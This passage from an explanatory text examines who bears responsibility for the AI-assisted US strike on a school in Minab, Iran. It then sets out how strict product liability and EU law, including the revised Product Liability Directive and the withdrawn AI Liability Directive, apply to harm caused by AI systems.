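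The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry found American forces were likely responsible. An Associated Press investigation and the UN mission reached similar conclusions. President Trump said in June that he did not think it was "us", and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

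The UN mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains that the finding is not legally binding, and that the White House and the State Department rejected it. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, but this does not establish that anyone who approved the strike knew it was a school. If they did not know, blame would depend on whether they could and should have found out.

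#### What the software did

Reports about AI's role rely heavily on unnamed sources and emphasise different things. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. Analysts had apparently missed a new wall and entrance in satellite photographs, and public information about the school. Later, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, then included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted the software's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg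 linked to staff cuts.

The two accounts are compatible. If both are right, people left an outdated record in a database, the software repeated it as a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. The software would then be one of several causes, like the bank's model in the lender case.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that the head of Palantir's UK business has said militaries decide how to use such tools. This is a claim about role responsibility, and it can be true whether or not Palantir should have made the software flag old records. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser, also blames the customers. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm,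 "so they don't get them".

Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude for tasks including "target identification" during the strikes on Iran. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Retired general David Petraeus gave his own assessment that a person made the final decision.

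#### What remains unpublished

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held it since. More than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account in July. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

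Until the findings appear, the public cannot tell who had seen any warning about the school, who approved the target, or how long they had to check it, all of which bear directly on accountability. The evidence published so far does not show whether blaming the analysts would be accurate or would make them a moral crumple zone for whoever cut the staff who checked for civilian harm.

Publication may leave some questions unanswered. When Airwars asked about a different strike for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Without a record of whether AI was used, nobody can later explain what it contributed or defend the decision to rely on it.

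### Compensation without blame

Governments and companies sometimes pay victims without admitting wrongdoing. O'Connor compares the Minab strike with an incident in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not admit legal liability. A settlement like this, or like Uber's with Herzberg's family, ends a legal claim without establishing who was to blame.

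Strict product liability goes further, because it lets a court order payment without finding fault. Suppose a company sells software that controls home boilers. Its engineers test an update as carefully as anyone could expect, but the update contains an error, and a boiler scalds a tenant. Under strict liability, the tenant has to prove that the product was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. She does not have to prove that the engineers were careless, so the court can order the company to pay her without examining what anyone knew or cared about, even though the engineers may not deserve anger.

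Making the company pay is easier to justify than condemning it. Watson's argument about fairness might seem to count against making it pay, since the engineers had no fair opportunity to do better. But the company chose to sell the software and knew the rule in advance, whereas the tenant had no say. The company can also buy insurance and include the cost in its prices.

In practice, strict liability sometimes overlaps with fault. To decide whether a design is defective, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which comes close to asking whether the designers made a poor decision. The Chamber of Commerce's objection to the Tesla verdict partly concerns how far such questions should go.

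The law can deal with AI in this way because it treats AI systems as objects. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that when an object causes harm, the law either traces responsibility to a person or treats the event as an "act of god". They interpret the seizure of ships in the same way, as a means of reaching absent or unknown owners. They expect this approach to come under strain as AI systems become more autonomous, but think today's liability cases may be manageable.

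### Defective software in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The older rules still govern earlier products. Software counts as a product whether it comes inside a device or runs on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

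Several of the directive's rules address the problems that worried Matthias. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The preamble adds that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's lift therefore could not escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. Manufacturers can also be liable for harmful updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

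Victims may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

One defence lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. This reintroduces a version of the knowledge condition, but the test is what anyone could have known rather than what the manufacturer knew. Member states can restrict the defence.

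The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data that people use professionally. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The executive stranded in Matthias's lift could claim for an injury but not for the missed meeting. A European customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on other law, and so would the refused applicant in the lender case, since she lost a loan.

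A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. It covered claims based on fault, which could include claims of discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The applicant would still have had to establish that the bank was at fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Without the directive, she has to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law and on her own country's rules about fault.
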